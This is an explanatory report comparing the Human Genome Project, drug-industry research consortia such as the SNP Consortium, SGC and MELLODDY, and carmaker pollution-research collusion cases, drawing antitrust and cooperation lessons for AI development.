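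The talks ended publicly in March 2000. In the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), a representative of the public project accused Celera of seeking "an effective monopoly over the human genome." The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Stands Fast on Retaining Genetic Data* reported Venter's reply that the company was "unapologetic in seeking a reasonable return." A week after the collapse, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair called for the rapid release of raw genome data. Investors mistook their call for opposition to all gene patents, and American biotechnology shares fell sharply.

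The two sides did cooperate on the fruit fly genome, which Celera published that same month with publicly funded scientists in Berkeley and groups in Europe. In his *Prepared Statement* (2000) to Congress, Venter called it the finest scientific collaboration he had ever taken part in. Celera used the fly to test its method, and the company probably had less to lose by sharing the fly's genome than by sharing human genes.

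Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, finally negotiated a truce. He had doubts about nightly release and had considered working with Celera in 1998, so Venter may have found him easier to trust. On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, appeared together at the White House to announce the "first survey" of the human genome.

The two sides promised to publish at the same time and then hold a conference to compare results, but the announcement did not create a joint venture, because they did not combine their money, staff or data. They also reported their progress separately. Collins said the public laboratories had mapped 97% of the genome and sequenced 85% of that, while Venter described Celera's first assembly, from the DNA of five people. Their articles appeared a day apart in February 2001, in different journals. Celera then stopped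 sequencing, and the public project declared its version complete in April 2003.

### Did Celera's restrictions slow later research?

When Celera published its draft, it had sequenced some genes that the public project had not yet reached. Academic scientists could use Celera's data without charge for non-commercial research but could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera imposed these restrictions through contracts rather than patents. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public laboratories sequenced it too, and by 2003 those laboratories had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

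In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams used this difference to study how restrictions affect later research. She compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others that became public in 2001.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40.1% | 56.3% |
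| Well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps overstate the effect of Celera's restrictions. The public laboratories had sequenced some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001. The remaining gaps ranged from 15% of the average for publications to 35% for tentative links. She put the overall reduction in later research and product development at 20 to 30%.

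Two further tests support Williams's conclusion. When the restrictions on a gene ended, the number of publications about it rose and stayed higher. Williams also compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar attention in earlier research, but several years later scientists still knew less about the 2003 group. The results were consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of about a year's research.

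Such short restrictions still mattered because companies had to negotiate licences, often after they had spent money on a product and were in a weak position to bargain. Even academics were sometimes unsure of the terms. One scientist told Williams she did not know whether she could share Celera's data with her graduate students.

Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than Williams's figures suggest. She did not assess whether Celera's entry was good or bad overall. If it led to the whole genome being sequenced a year or two sooner, that gain could outweigh the harm to research on 6% of human genes. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite her study as evidence that daily sharing was better for innovation than Celera's approach, but Williams did not compare daily release with a slower schedule, such as monthly release.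 Her results support open access in general, and a slower schedule might have worked almost as well.

### Is the project a model for AI?

In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral (2024) argues that the Human Genome Project is a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons are. Coral wants universities, national laboratories and companies to work together on AI's benefits instead of hoarding access. The history supports this better for publicly funded laboratories than for companies, since Celera and the public project failed to reach a deal even when both wanted one.

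Frontier AI developers are more like Celera than the Sanger Centre, because they sell access to what they produce. Drug companies did help fund the SNP Consortium, which published common genetic differences between people, but they made their money from drugs. An AI company that published its model weights would be giving away its main product. A government could pay for an open model, as the NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for an open genome, but private developers could then build on it without sharing their improvements.

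The project's ethics budget would be easier to copy. The American programme set aside 3% of its money, later 5%, to study the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genome research. At 5%, an annual budget of $200 million would provide $10 million. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the programme invited proposals from social scientists, ethicists and lawyers, among others. *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) argues for an AI counterpart.

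A fixed percentage is useful because managers cannot easily cut it when they fall behind a competitor. But the programme paid people to study problems without giving them the power to stop the sequencing. Clinton and Venter warned of genetic discrimination in 2000, but Congress did not pass a general law against it in health insurance and employment until 2008. That delay was tolerable because the harm developed slowly. An AI project might also need someone with the authority to delay a release.

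The genome was also unusually easy to share. It has a fixed length and, for any one DNA sample, a correct sequence. If two laboratories disagree about a letter, a third can read the same DNA again. Scientists could therefore divide the work, measure progress and say when they were nearly done, although they took until 2022 to fill most of the gaps left in 2003. AI development has no such endpoint. Two teams that train models separately will get different models, and there is no correct version to compare them with.

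Publishing the sequence also gave nobody an immediate dangerous capability, because scientists had to find out what a gene did before they could use it, which often took years. By contrast, a published AI model is ready to use, and its developer cannot take it back. Some other genomes are riskier to publish, since a skilled laboratory might use the genome of a deadly virus to recreate the virus.

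Rapid release would suit some other products of AI research better. For example, publishing the results of safety tests within a day would let a developer's competitors try to reproduce them without giving them a new model to run. The developer would still have good reason to withhold instructions for defeating its safeguards until it had fixed the weakness.

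## Drug companies: shared data, targets and models before competition begins

Drug companies compete over medicines, but since the 1990s they have often cooperated on the research that comes before a medicine. While Celera was selling genetic data to drug companies, ten large drug companies were jointly funding the free release of a related kind of data.

### Where competition begins

A drug company earns most of its money from patented compounds that regulators have approved for sale. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and nobody else may sell the compound during that time without permission. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of bringing a new drug to market in the billions of euros and the failure rate in clinical trials at around 90%.

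To design a compound, a company first needs to know its target, the protein in the body that the compound should act on. It also needs markers, measurable signs that show who has the disease and whether a treatment is working. This knowledge is not itself a product, and two companies that both know a protein drives a cancer can still find and patent different compounds that block it.

Safety data are also useful to share, because every company would like to know before it starts a trial if a type of molecule tends to damage the liver. Few can learn this from their own experience, because most get no more than one drug approved a year, according to *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine*. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that companies shared data from more than 10,000 safety studies in a European project called eTRANSAFE.

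Companies still give up an advantage when they share this knowledge. A company that finds a target won't lead to a drug benefits if its competitors keep spending money on it. Companies also keep the structures of new compounds secret until they have applied for patents.

### The SNP Consortium

People's DNA differs by a single letter at about one position in every thousand. Scientists call these differences single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, and use them to find genes that affect disease or drug response. In the late 1990s several companies planned to build private SNP databases and patent the useful entries.

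Drug companies had already seen biotechnology companies try to patent other pieces of DNA. By early 1994, one had applied for patents on 9,900 gene sequences and another claimed to have applied for patents on 40,000 more (Sturdy, 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*). Drug companies feared having to negotiate dozens of licences before they could sell a product. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one company's collection. Merck instead gave university scientists an initial $10 million to find the same kind of sequences and publish them so that nobody could own them.

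In April 1999 ten companies and the Wellcome Trust applied Merck's approach to single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). The companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999) sets out a two-year budget of $44 million, with $3 million from each company and $14 million from Wellcome. Each company's total contribution was less than the price of a one-year subscription to Celera's database. According to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, Wellcome's money helped persuade the companies to join.

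The companies paid academic centres to do the work. The Whitehead Institute, Washington University and the Sanger Centre looked for SNPs in DNA from 24 people of diverse origins, and Stanford helped map them to the genome. The consortium set quarterly targets and could move work away from a centre that missed them. Members had promised not to withdraw unless the project underperformed. Because no company lent staff or data, the consortium avoided the secrecy that had troubled SEMATECH.

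The consortium had to take care to keep the SNPs free of patents. If it had published a SNP before mapping its position, another company could have mapped it and tried to patent the result. If it had kept the SNP secret, another company could have found and claimed it first. The consortium therefore filed provisional patent applications in batches, which proved when it had discovered each SNP. Once it had mapped a SNP, it published the data and converted the application into a statutory invention registration. This American procedure blocked later patents on an invention without giving its owner any right to exclude others.

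The consortium released mapped SNPs every three months in the first year and planned monthly releases in the second. This was much slower than the daily release that the Bermuda Principles encouraged, but the delay was also meant to keep the data free. Companies that had paid nothing could download the map on the same day as members such as Pfizer.

The consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map at least half of them. It had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001, and the final total was 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. Contributions had by then passed $50 million, partly because Motorola, IBM and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech had joined. The public genome project helped the consortium exceed its target. Its growing sequence made SNPs easier to find and map, and it joined forces with the consortium in July 2000, according to the National Human Genome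 Research Institute's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000).

Sturdy argues that the companies acted to protect their own position, not out of public spirit. Free SNPs kept smaller biotechnology firms from gaining power over the drug companies. A commentator in The Independent called the alliance "a nice piece of anti-competitive work" at the smaller firms' expense. The charge has some basis, because large buyers had combined to destroy the market for data their suppliers hoped to sell. But they did it by paying for a better free product, which also helped universities and every drug company outside the group. By 2005 even the most confident sellers of SNP data had decided to release their own data.

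### A consortium that files no patents

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), founded in 2003, applies the same idea to proteins. It began with roughly £40 million for three years from the Wellcome Trust, Canadian public bodies and GlaxoSmithKline, and other drug companies joined later. Its scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins to help chemists design compounds that fit them. They also make chemical probes, compounds that switch one protein on or off so that researchers can see what that protein does.

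The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) files no patents. It says its scientists must make all their data, reagents and tools public without restrictions on use, including those they develop with companies. This rule avoids a lot of negotiation, because nobody has to decide in advance who will own a discovery or what it might be worth.

In return for their funding, companies help govern the consortium and can propose proteins for it to study. The SGC has kept its list of proposed proteins confidential because a company's choices could reveal which diseases it is working on. Proposing a protein lets a company learn about it sooner than it otherwise would, but doesn't give the company exclusive rights to the result.

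By 2013 the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) had produced 1,195 protein structures and 17 chemical probes and other tool compounds, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. In June 2026 the SGC (2026) reported more than 4,000 structures and more than 200 probes, plus over 140 probes donated by companies and universities.

RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* found that funders valued the SGC's speed and the reliability of its results. Many saw the consortium as a cheap way to explore new areas of biology before risking their own money. This is useful evidence of why companies pay, but the SGC commissioned the study, and funders' opinions don't show how many medicines resulted.

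### Matching public money with company work

Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) lets participants own what they discover. The European Union and EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade association, started it in 2008. Its second phase, IMI2, began calling for projects in 2014 and cost about €3 billion, according to the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), written by the consultancy Prognos. The EU committed €1.45 billion, drug companies €1.3 billion, and charities and firms from other industries €203 million.

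The large companies received none of the EU's money. More than half of it went to universities, and most of the rest to non-profit laboratories and small firms. The companies made almost nine tenths of their contribution in kind, such as staff time and laboratory work, about the same proportion as ITER's members. The matching is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a company can count research it might have done anyway.

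For most calls, a group of companies first agreed on a problem and promised resources, and academic teams then competed to join them. The companies drafted the topic descriptions, so the research was likely to be useful to them, but public money also tended to follow their priorities. A 2017 evaluation found that the process for setting the research agenda was not transparent enough.

An IMI participant normally owns the results it produces, may patent them, and gives its partners the access they need for the project. Companies can therefore share valuable knowledge without losing their rights to it, but the partners in each project have to negotiate terms. The 2017 evaluation recommended making the rules more flexible.

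IMI2 funded 123 projects, with an average of about six EFPIA companies in each. It met most of its targets.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New tools and processes that participating companies use | 50 | 524 |
| New ways to classify diseases or patients | 30 | 46 |
| Publications | 1,500 | 2,167 |
| Projects with outputs that outsiders can use | 50% | 58.3% |
| Projects involving patients' or health professionals' organisations | 80% | 63.1% |
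| Small and medium-sized firms' share of participations | 20% | 16.1% |
| Contributions from outside the drug industry | €300 million | €270 million |

The first target was probably too low, since the programme beat it tenfold. The count also gives a minor laboratory procedure the same weight as a new way to run clinical trials. But some results clearly mattered to people outside the projects. By the time of the evaluation, IMI2 projects had completed 24 regulatory procedures, twice the target. One example of such a procedure is getting the European Medicines Agency's opinion on a new method.

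### MELLODDY: training together without showing the data

MELLODDY, an IMI project that ran from 2019 to 2022, let ten drug companies learn from one another's compounds without seeing them. Over decades, each company had tested huge numbers of molecules and recorded which proteins they affected and which molecules were toxic. A computer model trained on all those results should predict the behaviour of new molecules better than one trained on a single company's results. But most of the molecules were unpatented trade secrets. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even a list of which companies had similar molecules would have revealed too much.

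The companies used federated learning, in which the data stay with their owners and only changes to the model travel. Each company's model had two parts. All ten shared the first part, or trunk, which learned general features of molecules. The second part, or head, turned those features into predictions for one company's own laboratory tests and never left that company. Training worked as follows:

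1. Each company used the same software to turn its molecules into lists of chemical features, and removed the names of tests and targets.
2. It ran a batch of these data through its copy of the model and compared the predictions with its real test results.
3. It calculated how to adjust the model to reduce the errors. It applied the adjustments for the head directly.
4. It disguised its adjustments for the trunk with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
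5. The server added up the ten sets of adjustments and returned the total. Every company made the same change to its trunk and began the next batch.

The disguise in step 4 works because the random numbers cancel out. Suppose three companies want to adjust one number in the trunk by 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one company adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 15, and B and C choose 22, the server receives these figures:

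| Company | Real adjustment | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 40 + 15 | 57 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 40 + 22 | −13 |
| C | −1 | −1 − 15 − 22 | −38 |
| Total | 6 | | 6 |

The server gets the right total without any company revealing its adjustment. In MELLODDY, the companies added another secret number that only they could remove, which hid the real total from the server too.

This protection was necessary. Oldenhof and colleagues cite tests in which an attacker who saw one company's undisguised adjustments could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a particular compound was in its data. With the disguise, a curious participant might still discover that one of the companies had tested a compound, but not which one. However, if a company left halfway through, the others could work out what it had contributed by comparing the model before and after. The recommended solution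 was a contract that let companies join or leave only in groups.

The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the companies trained models on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. All ten companies got better predictions from the shared models than from their own, but the gains were small. The shared models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. They could also make confident predictions for a typically 10% wider range of molecules.

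The first two figures are smaller than they sound, because they measure how much of the gap to a perfect model the companies closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the classification measure, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.70 and closed 4% of the gap would reach only 0.712. The gains were markedly larger for predicting safety and how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, where companies also have the least to lose by sharing. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

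Still, the final year's computing cost only about $1.2 million, or $120,000 per company. Avoiding a single bad drug candidate could easily save that much, though these figures leave out several years of staff time.

The benefits were also uneven. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan says that companies that put in a lot of data "didn't get much out," while those that put in little got more. Because the data was disguised, the companies could not easily measure what each had contributed, so they could not pay the largest contributors.

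### Protein-structure models and new public data

Drug companies have since begun to apply federated learning to models that predict protein structures. Developers trained the best-known of these models, AlphaFold, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds about 250,000 structures. Relatively few show a protein with a small drug-like molecule attached, which is what drug designers most need. Drug companies hold more of these structures privately.

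Several companies in the AI Structural Biology Network plan to train OpenFold3, an openly available model, on their private structures without revealing them. Amsen reports that the improved tool is meant to be public, so companies that contribute nothing would also benefit, as they did from the SNP map. The contributors presumably accept this because the model will get better at handling the kinds of molecules they work on.

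Other projects are more centralized. In 2025, Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives other companies access to some of Lilly's prediction models in exchange for letting Lilly train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted only about 50, after checking the quality of their science. This selection reduces the imbalance seen in MELLODDY, but TuneLab resembles a supplier with customers more than a partnership of equals. Five companies are also running a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and other biological drugs.

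Federated learning can't supply data that nobody has collected. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. His company has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the SGC that is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. OpenBind, based at a British particle accelerator, hopes to eventually determine half a million structures of proteins with molecules attached, twice the total number of structures now in the public archive.

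### Cooperation during COVID-19

The pandemic led drug companies to cooperate on manufacturing, which is much closer to the market than early research. In 2020 several companies were developing monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made immune proteins that could block the virus. Nobody knew which antibodies would work, and demand for a successful one might exceed what its developer could make. Preparing another company's factory would take months, so more people would have died if companies had waited for trial results before starting.

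Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GlaxoSmithKline asked the US Department of Justice whether they could exchange information about factories, capacity, raw materials and supplies, which would normally have been legally risky for competitors. On 23 July 2020 the department replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan. The companies had promised not to exchange information about prices or production costs, and to cooperate only as much and for as long as the pandemic required.

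Such a reply, called a business review letter, gives much less protection than an antitrust exemption. It describes what the department intends to do based on the facts it has been given, and it does not stop a private plaintiff from suing. Its main advantage was speed, because the department and the FTC had promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, whereas such reviews often take months.

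In September 2020 Amgen agreed to help manufacture Lilly's antibodies. The two companies might have made that deal without the letter, so it is hard to say how much the wider exchange achieved. IMI2 also opened an emergency call for coronavirus research, received 121 proposals and funded eight projects. One of them developed two tests that can tell COVID-19 from flu and other infections.

Much of this cooperation was temporary by design. New variants made the early antibodies ineffective, which removed most of the reason to exchange information about antibody factories. By the end of 2022 American regulators no longer allowed doctors to treat COVID-19 with any antibody aimed at the virus. Patent disputes returned even sooner. In October 2020 Moderna had promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. In March 2022 it limited the promise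 mainly to poorer countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech.

### Many data, few medicines

Critics complain that research alliances produce plenty of data but few medicines. In *The Role of Medical Structural Genomics in Discovering New Drugs* (2009), Van Voorhis, Hol and colleagues wrote that the number of new drugs since the start of genomics had fallen short of expectations. They cited more than 70 large compound searches against genetically identified bacterial targets and noted that none of the searches had produced a candidate for clinical trials. Science|Business reported that the 2017 evaluation of IMI2 found only limited examples of the programme delivering on its goals.

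Defenders reply that these alliances deliberately stop before developing a medicine, because companies would not share their work otherwise. They also argue that an evaluation after three years could hardly have found many medicines. Aled Edwards, who heads the SGC, told Amsen that a medicine takes 10 to 20 years from the discovery of its target.

Their best example is a compound that the SGC developed with a scientist in Boston and advice from GlaxoSmithKline. It killed cancer cells by blocking a kind of protein interaction that few people had considered a suitable target. The SGC gave the compound away, and more than 25 companies took up the research, and several soon had drugs in mid-stage trials, according to University of Toronto Magazine. Edwards thought giving it away had saved about three years. None of the companies had to negotiate for a licence, and Williams's study of Celera's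 genes suggests that such negotiations discourage research. But most drugs in clinical trials fail, so the research may still not produce a medicine.

The defence is reasonable, but it makes the alliances hard to judge. If a medicine appears 15 years later, nobody can say how much a free protein structure contributed, and if none appears, supporters can always ask for more time. Faster early research may also do little to shorten the whole process. Edwards expects AI tools to cut the first year of drug discovery to six months, which would save only 5% of a ten-year process. Most of the time and money goes into clinical trials, where companies compete.

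M4K Pharma, a Canadian company, is trying to develop an approved medicine through open research. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* proposes sharing results without patents through clinical trials. To earn back its costs, the company hopes to rely on the period after approval when regulators bar competitors from using its trial data to get their own versions approved.

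## Carmakers: joint pollution research that limited competition

From the 1950s, American carmakers pooled research on reducing pollution from cars. Drug companies shared research that each could then use to compete, but the US government accused the carmakers of cooperating to avoid competition. The European Commission later fined German carmakers over an agreement on diesel exhaust. Both groups of carmakers had lawful reasons to meet, which makes it harder to say where they went wrong.

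### The smog agreement of 1955

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, produced smog in a test chamber by shining ultraviolet light on petrol vapour, ozone and nitrogen oxides. Carmakers, who had denied that cars contributed to air pollution, now accepted that they did and gave the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In July 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' pollution-control patents without paying royalties.

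The carmakers had a good argument for cooperating. Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone who breathes the air, but it doesn't make a car faster or better looking, so few buyers would have paid extra for it. A Chrysler vice-president said in 1955 that the companies would solve the problem sooner by sharing what they knew. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

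The lack of demand also gave the companies a reason to want slow progress. A Du Pont scientist who visited Detroit in January 1960 reported that carmakers would install an exhaust device only after California had approved and requested it. A company that proved a device practical would therefore have helped impose the cost of installing it on itself.

The most detailed account of what followed is a confidential Justice Department memorandum, which Representative Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971). The staff who wrote it wanted criminal charges, so it gives only the prosecution's side, but it quotes company documents and grand jury testimony at length. The staff accused the carmakers of agreeing not to compete in publicising solutions, to announce any discovery on the same date, and to install devices only on an agreed date. Minutes from January 1958 show that senior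 engineers approved the idea of a single announcement and a uniform adoption date.

The agreement also weakened the position of outside inventors. If one carmaker licensed an invention, the others could license it at the same royalty. An inventor who accepted 10 cents per car from a small manufacturer therefore could not ask General Motors for 25 cents. The association's patent manager conceded to the grand jury that the first price became a ceiling, though he pointed out that the inventor would sell more units.

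The crankcase valve shows how the arrangement allegedly worked. In 1959 General Motors found that a valve used before the Second World War could stop fumes escaping from the crankcase, the source of about a quarter of a car's pollution. The 1955 agreement did not cover this type of device, so General Motors could have installed it first and advertised the fact. Instead the companies extended the agreement to cover it and decided to install the valve together, on 1961 models sold in California. According to an American Motors document, the valve would cost the customer about $10, and an early announcement might slow regulation.

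### What the government alleged and what courts decided

The Justice Department chose a civil suit over criminal charges. In January 1969 it sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under the Sherman Act, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents on them. According to Time, the department claimed that the companies could have installed the crankcase device nationwide a year before they did, on their 1963 models. It also claimed that they had falsely called exhaust controls for 1966 models technologically impossible and had given in only because outside firms had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage joint work on pollution.

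No court tried these claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969, affirmed 1970), a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the federal government and the carmakers agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. States and cities wanted the carmakers to admit liability, which would have helped them sue for triple damages. The carmakers refused to settle on those terms, and in October 1969 the court approved the decree without an admission.

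Besides banning agreements to delay, the original decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the summary published with the same court's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). The court's narrower *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still barred the companies from agreeing to delay installation or to restrict one another's decisions on installation dates, but it expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. The modified judgment expired after five years.

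The court came closest to judging the carmakers' conduct in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), when it dismissed 34 suits, most of them by states and cities. Many of the plaintiffs wanted the carmakers to install pollution controls on cars already sold. Judge Manuel Real wrote that the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself, but that the companies had agreed to withhold data and finished devices from the public unless all of them consented. He called the results of their cooperation "less than spectacular." However, he only assumed for the sake of argument that they had agreed to delay installation. He dismissed the suits because antitrust law exists to restore competition and could not be used to clean the air.

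By then, the carmakers were "competing like crazy," according to the plaintiffs themselves. The decree may have helped, but so did the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars. Nobody has established how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived without the 1955 agreement.

### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue generally cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

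Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this system, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. European law allows competitors to solve common technical problems together. The Commission said it had no objection to the companies standardising the tank's refill opening, discussing AdBlue quality, or jointly developing dosing software. Each company could use the results and still decide for itself how clean its cars would be.

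The companies broke the law when they agreed on the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Together, these figures limit how much AdBlue a car can use. For example, if a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if its engineers know that a larger dose would clean the exhaust better. The companies also shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each could therefore be confident that its competitors would not try to win customers by cleaning exhaust much better than the law required.

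The collusion lasted from June 2009 to October 2014, according to Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021). DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported that Volkswagen had to pay about €500 million and BMW about €375 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the cartel. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* notes that the Commission had never before treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was so unusual.

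The legal result is much firmer than in the American case, because the Commission made a formal finding and all the companies acknowledged their part. But they had a financial reason to settle, since doing so reduced their fines by 10%. The Commission did not accuse them of colluding over the illegal software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. It also did not have to work out how much pollution the agreement had caused, because it treated this kind of agreement as inherently harmful to competition.

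### Safety as a defence

The German carmakers could hardly claim that their agreement protected the public. American engineers made that claim about their ban on competitive bidding in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to quote a price before a client had chosen them, so a client could not compare prices for, say, three bridge designs. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and design structures that endangered the public.

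The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether cheap engineering is dangerous. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that a restriction makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is harmful in their market, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

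The Court left it to Congress to make exceptions for industries where competition might lead to worse work. Nearly every industry could argue for such an exception, and judges would have to decide case by case how much competition is safe for the public. The decision can still seem too strict, since price competition probably does lead some engineers to do worse work.

Individual engineers could still refuse to bid after the ruling. *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (1980), an article in a surveying journal, explained that the ruling only stopped the society from forbidding its members to bid. Clients can also choose engineers on skill alone, and governments can set minimum standards for bridges.

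Companies can also still set private standards together if the standards help buyers or suppliers. An association can publish a strength test for steel beams and certify those that pass, which lets buyers compare products they could not easily test themselves. The arrangement would be much harder to defend in court if members agreed not to sell uncertified beams, and harder still if they agreed not to exceed the standard. Courts would also consider whether members had written the test to exclude a competitor.

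### Do research ventures lead to collusion?

The carmaker cases cannot show how common this kind of abuse is. Sovinsky had studied whether firms join research ventures to collude. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) studied how firms' market shares change after they join. They took the 785 ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act between 1985 and 1999 and matched 1,013 of the participating firms to published accounts. They then compared these firms with others in the same industries that had not joined any venture.

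Members of a venture should sell more and gain market share if they use it to lower their costs, but if they use it to raise prices, they have to sell less and they lose some customers to outsiders. Suppose ten identical firms each make 10 units at a cost of $10 per unit, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units, which makes it $20. If two of the firms collude, in the standard model they cut their combined output from 20 units to 11. The other eight expand to 11 units each, and the price rises to $21. The colluding pair's market share falls from 20% to 11%.

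The results depended on who the partners were:

- Across all ventures, joining made no significant difference to a firm's market share.
- Firms whose partners were not competitors gained market share, which suggests that their research made them more efficient.
- Firms that met direct competitors tended to lose market share. The loss was clearest among firms with large networks of rivals, and the estimates indicated a problem once a firm met 18% or more of its competitors.

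The median industry in the data had 34 firms, so 18% means about six competitors. These networks were often larger than any single venture. In 1999 the oil company Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors through its ventures, but never more than five in the same one. Regulators who review each venture separately could easily miss the wider network.

Duso and colleagues (2014) still described the evidence on large networks as robust in the published article. The evidence is consistent with collusion but indirect, because they did not observe prices or any secret agreement. Members of large ventures might also lose market share because the ventures are hard to manage. To check this, they looked at large networks of non-competing firms and found that members gained market share. But competitors have more reason to hold back knowledge, so a venture between them could fail without collusion.

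Companies may also join because they expect to fall behind competitors, as SEMATECH's founders did. To correct for this, the study used firms' earlier characteristics, such as their patents, to predict which would join, but such corrections are rarely perfect.

The 18% threshold is also surprisingly low. In the example above, the colluding pair's profit falls from $200 to $121 because the outsiders take so many of their sales. In that simple model, collusion is profitable only if around 80% of the industry takes part. Small groups can profit from colluding when firms sell distinct products and compete on price, so the result is possible, but a fall in market share is not enough to explain it. The study justifies looking closely at ventures between many direct competitors, but it is much too weak to show that any particular venture was collusive.

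### Doing more together or agreeing to do less

The cases support a distinction between pooling research to improve results and agreeing to limit them. Carmakers can jointly develop a better exhaust filter if each remains free to install it first or improve on it, but they cannot agree on the earliest date anyone will install it or the most pollution anyone will remove. If five companies promise to remove at least 80% of a pollutant, one of them can still advertise that it removes 95%, which a promise to remove no more than 80% would prevent.

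Joint research can slow progress even when the partners have no explicit agreement to limit it. The Justice Department's staff argued that because carmakers had to share every advance, none could gain by being first. Cooperation can increase research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, but the research in that model lowers the firms' costs. Pollution controls raised the carmakers' costs without attracting buyers. Companies that maximise their joint profit will do as little of this kind of research as regulators allow, no matter how much of it they share.

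An agreement to slow down for safety, the kind of conduct at issue in a 2026 lawsuit over AI development, is harder to classify. Suppose two AI developers each have a model ready for release. Three more months of testing would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm to the public, but the delay would cost customers $400 million. A developer that waited alone would lose $300 million in sales to its competitor, so neither waits. If both agreed to wait, society would be $600 million better off.

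This agreement leads to more testing but slower releases. Legally, it looks much like the carmakers' alleged agreement on installation dates, because it takes away each company's freedom to release first. The developers could not defend it by arguing that competition to release quickly is dangerous, since the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from the engineers. They might do better by arguing that customers want tested models and cannot judge safety for themselves, but they would then have to explain why publishing the test results would not be enough.

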